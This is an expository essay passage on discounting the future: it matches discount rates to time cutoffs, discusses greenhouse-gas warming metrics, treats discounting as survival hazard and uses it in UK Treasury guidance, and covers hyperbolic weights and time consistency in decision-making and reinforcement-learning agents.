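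### Four rates for the same cutoff

Cutoffs and discount factors can lead to the same mistakes, but the discount rate that corresponds to a 100-year cutoff depends on which feature of the two weight functions has to match. The formulas are simplest in continuous time, where a cutoff at T has total weight T and exponential weights with rate r have total weight 1/r. Setting the totals equal gives r = 1/T, or 1 percent per year for a 100-year cutoff.

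One could instead match the average delay, the average date of a unit of weight. This is T/2 under the cutoff and 1/r under exponential weights, so r = 2/T, or 2 percent a year when T is 100. Or one could require that nearly all of the exponential weight fall before year 100. The share that falls later is e^(−rT), so allowing 5 percent to fall later gives a rate of about 3 percent a year, and allowing 1 percent gives about 4.6 percent.

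| What matches the 100-year cutoff | Discount rate | Weight in year 50 | Harm from the well in year 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 1 percent | 0.61 | 301 units |
| Average delay | 2 percent | 0.37 | 91 units |
| 95 percent of the weight by year 100 | 3.0 percent | 0.22 | 27 units |
| 99 percent of the weight by year 100 | 4.6 percent | 0.10 | 4 units |

The cutoff gives year 50 a weight of 1 and the harm from the well a value of 0, so none of these four rates matches it in either column. At any of these rates, the engineer would reject the cheap lining that she would choose using her cutoff.

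Two evaluators whose total weights match will put the same value on a benefit that stays constant forever, since 1 unit a year is worth 100 to both. If the benefit slowly grows or shrinks, the average delay matters too. A programmer who wants to stop a discounted calculation early needs to know how much weight lies after the stopping point, so she would use the 95 or 99 percent match. A 100-year horizon can therefore correspond to a discount rate of 1 percent or 3 percent, and the claim that it "implies" either rate means little unless it specifies what was matched.

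### Methane against carbon dioxide

In climate policy, researchers have matched a cutoff to a discount rate for a particular decision. Governments compare greenhouse gases by their global warming potential. To calculate it, analysts add up the extra heating, or radiative forcing, that a tonne of a gas causes over a set period, usually 100 years, and divide by the same total for a tonne of carbon dioxide. Tol, Berntsen and colleagues, in *Metrics for aggregating the climate effects of different emissions*, show that global warming potential is a special case of an economic measure, the ratio of the damages that the two gases cause. Among other assumptions, the special case uses a finite horizon and a discount rate of zero, so it has the same weights as the engineer's sum.

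The choice of horizon greatly changes how methane is weighted against carbon dioxide, because methane lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere while much of the carbon dioxide stays far longer. A tonne of methane counts as much as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and about 84 tonnes over 20. The shorter horizon leaves out most of the later warming from carbon dioxide, which makes cutting methane first more attractive.

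Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, looked for the discount rate at which the damages from the two gases stand in the same ratio as their warming potentials. They proceeded as follows:

1. They added a pulse of 28.3 million tonnes of methane to the atmosphere in 2011, on top of a standard scenario for future emissions. In a separate run, they added the same mass of carbon dioxide.
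2. They calculated how much of each gas would remain in every later year, how much heating it would cause, and how much the temperature would rise as a result.
3. They converted the warming into damage. In the main version, the share of world output lost each year is proportional to the square of the warming, so the loss in money also rises as the economy grows.
4. They discounted the yearly damages up to 2500 at rates between 0.5 and 15 percent, and divided the total for methane by the total for carbon dioxide.
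5. For each discount rate, they found the horizon at which methane's warming potential equals that ratio.

They repeated this for 972 combinations of assumptions about emissions, economic growth, the climate's sensitivity and the way damage rises with temperature, among other things. The 100-year horizon matched a median discount rate of 3.3 percent, and the middle half of the results lay between 2.7 and 4.1 percent. The 20-year horizon matched a median of 12.6 percent, and the middle half lay between 11.1 and 14.6 percent. A discount rate of 3 percent corresponded to a horizon of 118 years, and a rate of 7 percent to 38 years.

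The match works because the two gases do their damage at different times. A century after the pulse, the warming from methane has fallen to 4 percent of its peak and the warming from carbon dioxide to 51 percent. Sarofim and Giordano compared the methane pulse with 24.8 times as much carbon dioxide, which does the same total damage at a discount rate of 3 percent. The methane does more damage for the first 42 years, and the carbon dioxide does more after that. Raising the discount rate reduces the weight of later damage most, as does shortening the horizon.

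None of the simple formulas would have predicted both results, because each gives a fixed product of the horizon and the matching rate, such as 1 for total weight or 3 for the 95 percent match. The product is actually 3.3 for the 100-year metric and about 2.5 for the 20-year one. The result also depends on the gas. For nitrous oxide, which lasts about 121 years, Sarofim and Giordano found no horizon at which the warming potential was as high as the damage ratio at 3 percent, so no cutoff corresponds to a 3 percent discount rate for that gas, though one does for methane.

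The matching rate also depends heavily on assumptions about the economy. When Sarofim and Giordano held world output constant, the discount rate that matched the 100-year metric fell from 3.3 to 1.2 percent. In the main version, growth raises the monetary value of later damages, so a higher discount rate is needed to offset it. The rate also fell, to 2.6 percent, when they stopped counting damages after 100 years, because that cutoff already removes some of carbon dioxide's late damage. Stopping at 150 years did not change the median.

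Mallapragada and Mignone, in *A theoretical basis for the equivalence between physical and economic climate metrics*, reach similar figures by a different method. They say that a horizon can serve as a proxy for a discount rate if the warming potential is regarded as an approximation to the ratio of damages. Unlike earlier derivations of the link, theirs does not need to assume that damage rises in proportion to temperature. Under assumptions they consider reasonable and test with a simplified climate model, a 100-year horizon corresponds to a discount rate of about 3 percent and a 20-year horizon to about 7 percent or more. The two studies agree closely on the 100-year metric and less closely on the 20-year one, although "or more" does not exclude the other study's 12.6 percent.

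Their shared condition is substantial, because a government that wants to keep warming below 2 degrees may not care about the ratio of total damages. Sarofim and Giordano say their approach isn't designed for such a target.

The match between 100 years and a rate of 3.3 percent also doesn't show that anyone chose the horizon because they believed in the rate. Sarofim and Giordano suggest that 100 years may have caught on partly because it was the middle of the three horizons (20, 100 and 500 years) that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) analysed in its first assessment. They quote the panel's fifth assessment as saying that "there is no scientific argument for selecting 100 years compared with other choices". Climate policy has used the 100-year metric extensively, as the IPCC notes in its sixth assessment, but this makes the metric convenient without justifying the choice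 of 100 years. The sixth assessment presents it as one physical metric among several and leaves the links to costs and damages to another volume.

### How much of the 3.3 percent is pure time preference

Sarofim and Giordano measured damage in money, so their 3.3 percent is a consumption discount rate, or δ + ηg in the Ramsey formula. They cite a forecast that output per head will grow by 2.1 percent a year this century. If η is 1, growth accounts for 2.1 points of the rate and δ is 1.2 percent. If η is 1.5, growth accounts for 3.15 points and δ is 0.15 percent.

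If η is 2, as in the French report and Nordhaus's figures, δ is −0.9 percent. An evaluator who gave all generations equal weight would then use a discount rate of 4.2 percent, which corresponds to a horizon shorter than 100 years. By her standard, the 100-year metric would give later damages too much weight.

The run with constant output provides a rough check on the first of these figures. When η is 1, losing 1 percent of consumption harms a rich person as much as a poor one. Damage measured as a share of output then tracks the loss of welfare per head, so the rate that matches the 100-year metric is an estimate of δ itself. That rate was 1.2 percent, the same as 3.3 minus 2.1. The agreement is partly luck, because the growth forecast covers only this century and the damage calculation runs to 2500.

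Sarofim and Giordano also tried a discount rate that follows the Ramsey formula from year to year, with δ at 0.01 percent. They set the rate to average 5 percent over the first thirty years, and it averaged 1.5 percent over the whole period. The matching horizon was 135 years with their standard growth assumptions and 90 years with high growth. An evaluator with almost no pure time preference could therefore arrive at something close to the 100-year metric because she expects later people to be richer. Any δ that remains may represent the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the damage, rather than pure time preference.

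This explanation fails for the 20-year metric. With growth at 2.1 percent and a rate of 12.6 percent, δ is 10.5 percent if η is 1 and 8.4 percent if η is 2. δ would be zero only if η were 6, three times the highest published value that Greaves compares. At 8.4 percent, the weight on welfare halves about every eight years, whereas in Ramsey's illustration it halves every hundred. Even with Mallapragada and Mignone's lower figure of 7 percent, δ is still 2.8 percent if η is 2.

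People who favour a 20-year horizon usually have other reasons. Some want to draw attention to gases that warm the planet quickly, and some fear that fast warming will push parts of the climate past a point of no return. Under Parfit's rule, an analyst should count such dangers directly as damage. Sarofim and Giordano counted one of them by adding a cost for the speed of warming. This made little difference in most scenarios, but in the one with the lowest emissions it cut the horizon that matches a 3 percent discount rate from 94 years to 54, still well over twice the 20 years these people propose.

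## Discounting for the chance that the future does not arrive

An evaluator who cares equally about every year but thinks each might be the last weights the years the same way as one who discounts exponentially. She can therefore defend giving later years less weight without claiming that later people matter less. Her defence relies on Sidgwick's exception for doubts about whether later people will exist.

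Suppose a town has welfare u₀ this year, u₁ next year, and so on for as long as it exists. After each year it continues with probability γ, and otherwise it ends for good. An evaluator adds up the welfare of the years in which the town exists, without discounting, and ranks options by the expected total, which is the average over the town's possible lifetimes, weighted by their probabilities.

The town lasts exactly n years if it continues n − 1 times and then ends, which has probability γ^(n−1)(1 − γ). So the expected total is

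(1 − γ)u₀ + γ(1 − γ)(u₀ + u₁) + γ²(1 − γ)(u₀ + u₁ + u₂) + …

Now collect everything that multiplies a single year's welfare. The welfare of year 2 appears in the third term and in every later one, so its multiplier is

γ²(1 − γ) + γ³(1 − γ) + … = γ²(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ²

because the series in the last bracket adds up to 1/(1 − γ). By the same steps, the multiplier for year t is γ^t, which gives

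expected total = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

Fox (2016) derives this result for costs in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. A discounted problem can be treated as one with a finite horizon of unknown length, so he considers it a mistake to think of the horizon as infinite. The total weight, 1/(1 − γ), is then the expected number of steps. With γ at 0.99, the town lasts 100 years on average, but half of such towns would end within 69 years, and 37 percent would last longer than 100.

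The result requires the evaluator to be neutral about risk, meaning that she values a 50 percent chance of 2 units the same as 1 unit for certain. As Fox specifies, the chance of ending must also be the same at every step, regardless of what has happened or what anyone does.

### Other weights as chances of survival

Any weight function w that starts at 1, never rises and approaches 0, whether or not it is exponential, can be read as giving the probability w(t) that the town lasts at least until year t. The probability that year T is the town's last is then w(T) − w(T + 1), and these probabilities add up to 1. Scoring an option with the weights gives the same result as scoring it with every possible hard cutoff and averaging those scores using these probabilities.

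For example, suppose the engineer thinks the town's last year is equally likely to be year 50, year 100 or year 200. Her weight is 1 through year 50, two-thirds through year 100, one-third through year 200 and 0 after that. The poisoned well in year 120 counts for a third of its 1,000 units, so the cheap lining scores about −332. If she instead scored the lining separately with each cutoff, she would get +1, +1 and −999, which also average about −332.

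On this reading, the discount rate is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the process ends, given that it has lasted so far. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) defines the hazard rate as −s′(t)/s(t), where s(t) is the probability of surviving until t. This is the formula for the discount rate with s in place of w. A known, constant hazard rate λ gives s(t) = e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ). Uncertainty about the rate can produce hyperbolic weights.

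A few weight functions cannot be read as the chance that the process lasts until a given time. Hellweg and colleagues also tried negative discount rates, which push later weights above 1, and a probability cannot exceed 1. If the weights level off above zero, the level they approach is the chance that the process never ends.

Nearly any declining weights can represent survival probabilities, so the weights alone are not evidence that an evaluator believes those probabilities. For example, two evaluators who both use a γ of 0.99 will rank every set of options the same way, even if one uses it because she thinks the town has a 1 percent chance of ending each year and the other because he is impatient.

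### A cutoff as certain doom

A hard cutoff at year 100 puts all the probability of the future ending on that date, so the hazard is zero until then. Fox includes the fixed horizon as another special case of a process that ends, by adding the current step to the description of the situation and stopping the process when the count reaches T.

The engineer could justify the cheap lining by a belief about when the town will end only if she were more than 99.9 percent sure that nobody will be drinking from the well in year 120, because a 0.1 percent chance of losing 1,000 units cancels the saving of 1. If the town faced a constant hazard of ending, that hazard would have to be about 5.8 percent a year to justify such confidence, and the town would last about 17 years on average.

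A planner would have to be far more certain that the world will end before she could prefer a billion deaths in year 101 to a cold in year 100. If the world has lasted until year 100, she would have to put the chance that it lasts one more year below one in four trillion.

### Whether hazard weights express pure time preference

At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the well in year 120 has a weight of 0.30, because there is a 30 percent chance that anyone will be there to drink from it. The evaluator doesn't value anybody's welfare less for coming later, since in the other 70 percent of cases there is no welfare to value. If she learned that the town would certainly last, she would raise the weight to 1, so under the test she has no pure time preference. The impatient evaluator with the same γ would leave the weight at 0.30, so he does have one.

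This defence covers only the chance that nobody is there to be affected, and it holds only if the hazard is real and correctly estimated. If the true hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the evaluator uses 1 percent, the well counts for 301 units when it should count for 887. She gives the future the same weight as somebody who knows the true hazard and adds a pure time preference of 0.9 percent. Unlike that person, she will correct her figure when someone shows her the evidence, but until then her decisions are just as bad for the people of year 120.

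She must also apply the hazard only once. If a hydrologist's estimate of the harm already allows for the chance that everyone will be gone, multiplying it by a survival probability counts that chance twice. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) point out that any adjustment to the discount rate can be made instead by adjusting the expected benefits. They would use the discount rate only for timing and for risks that a project shares with society as a whole, and account for everything else in the estimates of benefits and costs. This is close to Parfit's advice to weigh each reason directly.

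### What governments have assumed

The Stern Review's δ of 0.1 percent a year is an allowance for the chance that humanity will become extinct. It can look like mild impatience because δ in the Ramsey formula includes both a hazard rate and pure time preference.

The Green Book, the British government's manual for appraising public spending, separates pure time preference from catastrophic risk. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets pure time preference at 0.5 percent and the catastrophic risk term, L, at 1 percent. Adding 2 percentage points for growth gives a headline rate of 3.5 percent.

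| Annual rate, if it stays constant | Weight in year 100 | Weight in year 500 | Harm from the well in year 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review, extinction: 0.1 percent | 0.90 | 0.61 | 887 units |
| Green Book, catastrophic risk: 1 percent | 0.37 | 0.007 | 301 units |
| Green Book, catastrophic risk and pure time preference: 1.5 percent | 0.22 | 0.0006 | 165 units |

If the rates in the first two rows are true hazards, the weights are chances of survival. The Stern Review's figure implies that humanity has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and an expected future of 1,000 years. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance falls to 37 percent and the expected future to 100 years. Humanity is about 90 times as likely to survive 500 years at the Stern Review's rate as at the 1 percent rate.

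The Treasury, however, lowers its rates in steps after year 30 because the values used to calculate them are uncertain. It publishes no separate L for later years, but it reduces its standard rate, its rate for health and its rate without pure time preference in the same proportions. If L falls in those proportions too, the chance of survival is about 42 percent over 100 years and 8.5 percent over 500.

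Even these figures are not the Treasury's forecast of how long Britain will last, because L covers other risks too. The Treasury's examples include natural disasters not directly connected to a project. L also contains a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes. Freeman and Groom describe L as a mixture of existential risk, mortality and obsolescence in unspecified quantities, and only the first of these is clearly a chance that nobody will be left to benefit.

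They recommend keeping L at 1 percent but justifying it instead as a premium for risk that a project shares with the whole economy. A project that pays most when people are already well off does less good than its average payoff suggests. Like the growth term, this is a reason to discount money, and it does not depend on whether later people will exist.

Disasters that leave survivors can even lower the discount rate. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster before some later date. If it would kill everyone, an extra unit of consumption at that date is worth 90 percent as much in expectation as it would be without the risk. If it would instead halve everyone's consumption, and η is 1, the extra unit would do twice as much good after the disaster, so in expectation it is worth 110 percent as much. Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 points from the Ramsey formula to allow for rare disasters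 that leave survivors.

The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had cut the headline rate to 3 percent. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and 5 in part. Freeman and Groom had proposed the same headline rate, combining a 2 percent risk-free rate with a 1 percent risk premium.

In its February guidance, HM Treasury told analysts appraising projects with effects beyond 50 years to repeat the calculation without pure time preference but to keep L, the hazard term. A benefit of £1 million in year 100 is worth about £51,000 today with pure time preference and £77,000 without it. The Treasury treated the difference as an estimate of the wealth that pure time preference transfers from future people to present ones. Freeman and Groom would drop the second calculation and have analysts report the undiscounted effects over time, so that officials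 can discuss fairness separately.

For effects on health and life, the February guidance also excluded growth, because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. This left a rate of 1.5 percent for the first thirty years, two-thirds of which was L. With the later reductions in the rate, the poisoned well would count for about 223 units, so the town should still choose the expensive lining.

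### Acts that change the hazard

Discounting by an accurate survival probability can still give the wrong answer if the options affect survival. Suppose a town enjoys 10 units of welfare a year, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that an old dam will burst and destroy the town. Its expected total welfare is 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000 units. Repairing the dam would reduce welfare by 50 units now and cut the annual chance of a burst to 0.5 percent. Before subtracting those 50 units, the expected total would rise to 10/(1 − 0.995), or 2,000 units, so the repair would bring a net gain of 950.

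An evaluator who fixes γ at 0.99 in advance uses the same weights for both options. The repair doesn't improve any year that arrives, so she values the town's future at 1,000 units either way and scores the repair at −50. She would refuse it however little it cost. Her value of γ is right for the town without the repair, but she has assumed that nothing can change γ.

The value of a safer year depends on how much welfare would follow it. Suppose an inspection cuts this year's risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and leaves later risks unchanged. If the years from next year on are worth 1,000 units, the inspection is worth 5. If the hazard were going to fall to 0.1 percent after this year, those later years would be worth 10,000 units, and the same inspection would be worth 50. An evaluator who uses a hard cutoff at T to represent certain doom makes a more extreme error, because she cannot assign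 any value to postponing the end beyond T.

According to a UK government policy paper, a high L implies that society should consume relatively more in the near term. This is reasonable if nobody can influence the hazard. But in the town below the dam, where a repair could reduce the hazard, it might encourage people to spend the repair money on other things.

The remedy is to account for the hazard in the forecast instead of the weights. Fox represents an ending as a state that the process never leaves and in which it incurs no further costs. An evaluator can then estimate each option's chance of reaching that state and add up welfare without discounting. She could also let γ vary with the action, which Fedus and colleagues cite Pitis (2019) as allowing. This gives the right total if γ for each action is the true chance of continuing.

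Freeman and Groom recommend a lower discount rate for some protective projects, such as preparing for pandemics, because these projects deliver their benefits when society is poor and extra resources do the most good. The rate starts at 1.5 percent instead of 3, and it gives a benefit in year 100 a weight of 0.34 instead of 0.08. This makes protective projects look better, but an analyst who uses the lower rate has still not estimated how much a project reduces the chance of extinction, or how much later welfare depends on it.

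Including that welfare raises the question of whether adding people makes an outcome better. This question does not arise in ordinary discounting because, as Greaves notes, the standard framework takes the size of the population as given. Using the same sum to compare futures with different numbers of people would commit the evaluator to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, including that of any extra people. The net gain of 950 units from repairing the dam depends on this view. Someone who sees no value in adding happy lives might count only the flood's effects on people who will exist anyway, and would value the repair less. But they would still have to ask how much the repair reduces the risk of a flood.

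### Whose ending counts

Fedus and colleagues discount a reward by the probability that the agent, the program learning to act, will survive to collect it. They interpret γ as the chance at each step that the episode, a single run of the task, will continue. This makes sense if the reward matters only to the agent. A person saving for her own retirement can likewise allow for the chance that she will die before spending the money.

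Discounting by an agent's own chance of survival makes no sense for effects on others who will still be there. Suppose a contractor is choosing the lining for a town's waste pit. A cheap lining would save 1 unit but poison a well in year 120, a harm of 1,000 units. If the firm has a 6 percent chance of closing each year, its chance of still existing in year 120 is about 0.06 percent. Weighted by that chance, the harm counts for only 0.6 units, so the firm installs the cheap lining. But people will go on drinking from the well after the firm has closed, so the right weight is the chance that those people will be there. Similarly, a program managing the town's water should not ignore the pipes it corrodes just because it will be out of service in three years.

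The contractor's own survival does matter when a plan depends on its continued work. Suppose the contractor could keep the well safe by pumping, at a cost of 1 unit a year, or by clearing the pit now for 100 units. If it stops pumping, nobody takes over, and the people who use the well lose 1,000 units. With a 6 percent chance of closing each year, the contractor would pump for about 17 years on average. If it ends the sum when it closes, pumping costs about 17 units and looks much better than clearing the pit. If the town is still there and the contractor also counts the well users' loss, the total rises to about 1,017 units, and the chance that the contractor will close becomes the main reason to clear the pit.

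Governments can confuse different kinds of endings in the same way. Freeman and Groom recommend leaving individual mortality out of the social discount rate. Everyone who drinks from a new reservoir today will eventually die, but the reservoir will supply whoever lives there next. Freeman and Groom also recommend accounting for obsolescence in the estimates of a project's net benefits instead of in the rate. A waste pit may become obsolete long before it stops leaking, and a discount for obsolescence would reduce the weight given to the leak as well as to the pit's benefits.

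In its February guidance, HM Treasury recognises that the relevant hazard depends on who is affected. It warns that Britain's discount rate may not suit aid projects whose costs and benefits fall on people in other countries, because the probability of catastrophe can differ significantly between countries.

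## Hyperbolic decay and horizons that move forward

A known, constant hazard leads to exponential weights. An evaluator who doesn't know the hazard may arrive at hyperbolic weights instead, which fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly:

w(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Here k is a positive number that sets how fast the weight falls at the start. The discount rate, −w′(t)/w(t), is k/(1 + kt). With k at 0.05 a year, the rate is 5 percent now, 0.83 percent in year 100 and 0.1 percent in year 1,000. The poisoned well in year 120 has a weight of one-seventh, so it counts for 143 units. At a constant 5 percent a year, it would count for about 2.5 units.

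Because the rate keeps falling, hyperbolic discounting gives nearly the same weight to one distant century as to the next. With k at 0.05, a harm in year 1,100 counts for 91 percent as much as the same harm in year 1,000, and a harm in year 10,100 counts for 99 percent as much as one in year 10,000. At a constant 1 percent rate, each century of delay cuts a harm's weight to 37 percent of what it was. An evaluator with a 100-year cutoff also weights the distant centuries equally, but only because she gives them all zero weight.

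Hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity. Their total through year t is about ln(1 + kt)/k, which is 36 by year 100, 79 by year 1,000 and 124 by year 10,000. So there is no effective horizon in Leike's sense, because no finite number of years accounts for 95 percent of an infinite total. A benefit of 1 unit a year for ever would outweigh any cost the town could pay now. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that the other commonly used weights have finite totals. They suggest raising 1 + kt to a power slightly above 1, which makes the total finite. With k at 0.05 and a power of 1.1, the total is about 200.

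### Changing one's mind without learning anything

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the best-known consequence of a falling discount rate with a choice about money. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights with k at 0.2 a day fit both choices. From 30 days away, the $100 is worth 100/7, or $14.29, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or $15.28. On day 30, the $100 is worth $100 and the $110 is worth only 110/1.2, or $91.67.

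Exponential weights can't produce this reversal. The extra day multiplies the value of the later sum by γ, whether that day is tomorrow or a month away. A person therefore prefers the $110 in both cases if their γ is above 0.909, and the $100 in both if it is below.

A town with hyperbolic weights could put off a clean-up in the same way. Suppose the work costs 100 units in one year and brings benefits of 110 the next, and k is 0.2 a year. Viewed from thirty years before the work, the plan has a net value of about +1, so the town approves it. When the year comes, the net value is −8.3 and the town drops the plan. It may then approve the same work for thirty years later and drop it again when that year comes.

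Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the weight on an effect depends only on how far away it is, only exponential weights always avoid such reversals. Lattimore and Hutter generalise this to evaluators whose weights may also change with their age. They prove that an evaluator is time-consistent in every possible situation exactly when her weights at any later date are her original weights for the remaining years, all multiplied by the same positive number.

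The weights on two different years affect a choice between rewards in those years only through their ratio. The evaluator's rankings of such rewards therefore stay the same as time passes if and only if these ratios do. Strotz's result follows from this. Suppose weights depend only on delay. The weight on an effect two years away, relative to one a year away, is w(2)/w(1) today. Next year, both effects will be a year closer, and the ratio will be w(1)/w(0). Consistency requires the two ratios to be equal. The same reasoning applies to every later pair, so each weight must be the same multiple, γ, of the one before.

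A fixed horizon meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Whether the engineer evaluates the lining today or in year 60, she weights every remaining year through year 100 at 1 and every later year at 0. A rolling horizon doesn't meet the condition, because year 101 has a weight of 0 today and 1 next year, and multiplying 0 by a constant can't give 1. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) draws the same distinction and uses a fixed lifetime for its agents to keep their plans consistent.

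However, a consistent planner can still be unfair to later people. If the engineer's horizon is fixed at year 100, she never changes her mind about the cheap lining. Even in year 99 she ignores the leak due in year 120, which then poisons the well. With a rolling 100-year horizon, she chooses the cheap lining today and regrets it in year 20, when year 120 comes within range. If the town can still replace the lining for 5 units, she will recommend that. The town ends up 4 units worse off than if it had bought the expensive lining at the start, but nobody drinks poisoned water.

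### A reward that the agent never collects

A rolling horizon can also cause endless delay. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward that grows with waiting, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next one. At the first step, it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to collect then. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It keeps waiting at every later step and never receives anything.

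An agent with a longer rolling horizon still never collects the reward. If it counts 100 steps, it always plans to collect at the hundredth, where the reward is largest, but that step is always 99 steps away. With a horizon fixed at step 50, the agent would wait until step 50 and collect 50/51.

An agent with exponential weights also collects the reward. With γ at 0.9, the reward is worth 0.5 if the agent takes it at once, 0.6 after one step, 0.6075 after two and 0.583 after three. So the agent waits two steps and takes 3/4, as it planned from the start. The agent that waits for ever plans at every step to collect the reward but never does, whereas the robot that stayed at position 0 for ever had planned to stay there.

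Game-playing programs commonly look a fixed number of moves ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter say that this problem seldom seems to affect them seriously, presumably because few strategic games reward waiting in this way. A forest that gains value every year does reward waiting, so a town that planned its felling with a rolling horizon might never cut a tree. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that discount weights that are nearly time-consistent cause little regret, so an exponential discounter loses little by adding a rolling cutoff that is far enough ahead.

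An agent might do better if it could foresee its changes of mind. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes three kinds of agent. A naive agent solves the problem again at every moment, as the waiting agent does. A pre-committed agent forces its later selves to follow the first plan. A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will want and looks for a plan that none of them would abandon.

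For the waiting agent with a two-step horizon, Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two plans of this last kind. The agent can collect at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered ones. Under the first plan, it takes 1/2 immediately because it knows it would not collect at step 2, and step 3 is beyond its horizon. Under the second, it waits one step and takes 2/3. Both plans are stable but bring different rewards, and Lattimore and Hutter see the difficulty of choosing between such plans as another reason to use consistent weights.

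### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown hazard

Hyperbolic weights can come from uncertainty about a hazard rate, even without impatience. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers someone who may lose a future reward at a constant hazard rate but does not know what that rate is. The same reasoning applies to a town that may cease to exist. If the engineer knew the town's hazard rate λ, she would put its chance of lasting until time t at e^(−λt). Since she doesn't, she averages this chance over all the hazard rates she thinks possible.

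Suppose her prior, meaning the probabilities she starts with, is an exponential distribution with mean k. Its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so she thinks low hazards likelier than high ones. The chance of survival is then

s(t) = ∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. The integral of e^(−aλ) over that range is 1/a, and here a is 1/k + t, so

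s(t) = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The average falls more and more slowly because towns with high hazards end early, so most that last for centuries have low hazards. If the engineer's average estimate of the hazard is 5 percent a year, she gives the town a one-in-seven chance of reaching year 120. If she knew the hazard was exactly 5 percent, the chance would be about one in 400.

The shape of the prior matters too. Fedus and colleagues give the weights for a uniform prior, which makes every hazard up to some maximum equally likely. With a maximum of 10 percent, the average hazard is again 5 percent, but the chance of reaching year 120 is one in twelve. So three evaluators who all expect a hazard of 5 percent would count the poisoned well as 143, 83 or 2.5 units of harm. The infinite total weight under the exponential prior is the town's expected lifetime. The town has an even chance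 of ending within 20 years, but its expected lifetime is infinite because the prior includes hazards arbitrarily close to zero.

Fedus and colleagues applied Sozou's result to programs that learn by trial and error. Such programs usually estimate the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next situation, which works only if γ is constant. But hyperbolic weights are an average of exponential ones, so the researchers had a program learn values for many discount factors at once and took a weighted average of those values.

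The first test used a simple world where an agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path number i is i² steps long and pays a reward of i. On each attempt the agent faces a new, unknown hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. The hyperbolic estimates of each path's value had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor (γ). But an agent with γ at 0.975 still chose the best path, so the more accurate estimates made no difference to the decision in this test. They also depended on a good guess about the hazard. When the agent assumed half the true mean, its error rose to 0.814, worse than with the best single γ.

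Fedus and colleagues then modified Rainbow, a strong program for playing Atari games. The version that acted on hyperbolic values did better than the original on 14 of 19 games. A second version, which learned values for many discount factors but acted on only one, did about as well. The researchers concluded that the improvement came from learning over several horizons at once, since choosing actions hyperbolically made no significant difference.

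### What an evaluator does after surviving

On any single day, someone with hyperbolic impatience and someone with Sozou's uncertainty about the hazard make the same choices. Their choices diverge over time because the second person learns from surviving. If the process has lasted t₀ steps, she considers high hazards less likely than before. Her distribution over hazards is still exponential, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + kt₀).

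Suppose two people discount with k at 0.2 a day, one out of impatience and the other out of fear that the offer will lapse. Both prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Thirty days later the offer still stands. The impatient person uses the same curve, values tomorrow's $110 at $91.67 and takes the $100. The other is less worried because the offer has lasted, so she lowers her k to 0.2/7, or about 0.029. She values tomorrow's $110 at $106.94 and waits for it as she had planned.

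She is consistent because updating meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Once she has reached day 30, her chance of lasting until day 31 is s(31)/s(30). She divides every remaining weight by the same number, s(30), so their ratios don't change. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that for any pattern of hazard, someone who updates correctly on survival is time-consistent if and only if her pure time preference is exponential, which includes having none.

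Halevy adds that all the experiments he knew of questioned people at a single point in time. Such experiments can show that people discount a delay less when it is further off, but they can't show whether anyone would reverse a choice a month later. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) similarly distinguish between discounting a payoff because it may never arrive, which they treat as an addition to pure time preference, and pure time preference that itself varies with delay.

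Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, recount an example of a preference reversal. In February, most people would supposedly choose seven hours of tax paperwork on April 1 over eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they would rather put it off. Sozou's model can't explain this. Dasgupta and Maskin say it predicts the opposite, because each week that the chore doesn't disappear is evidence of a low hazard, and so a reason to give the later pain more weight. This is slightly too strong, because the choice of date matters only if the chore survives until April 1, and a person who reasons correctly has already allowed for that in February. By Halevy's theorem, her preference for April 1 should be exactly as strong in March as it was in February.

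A reversal doesn't prove pure time preference either. In Dasgupta and Maskin's own model, a blackbird waits by a blackberry bush because blackberries hold more food than raspberries and, though they usually ripen later, may ripen early. The longer they stay unripe, the less likely an early meal becomes, and the bird may do better to switch to the raspberries. It switches because it has learned something, so it would not have wanted to prevent the switch in advance. In experiments that Dasgupta and Maskin discuss, many pigeons chose a larger, later meal and then switched to a smaller, earlier one. A large share of the birds that often switched eventually learned to peck a key that made switching impossible, which is better evidence of inconsistency than the switching alone.

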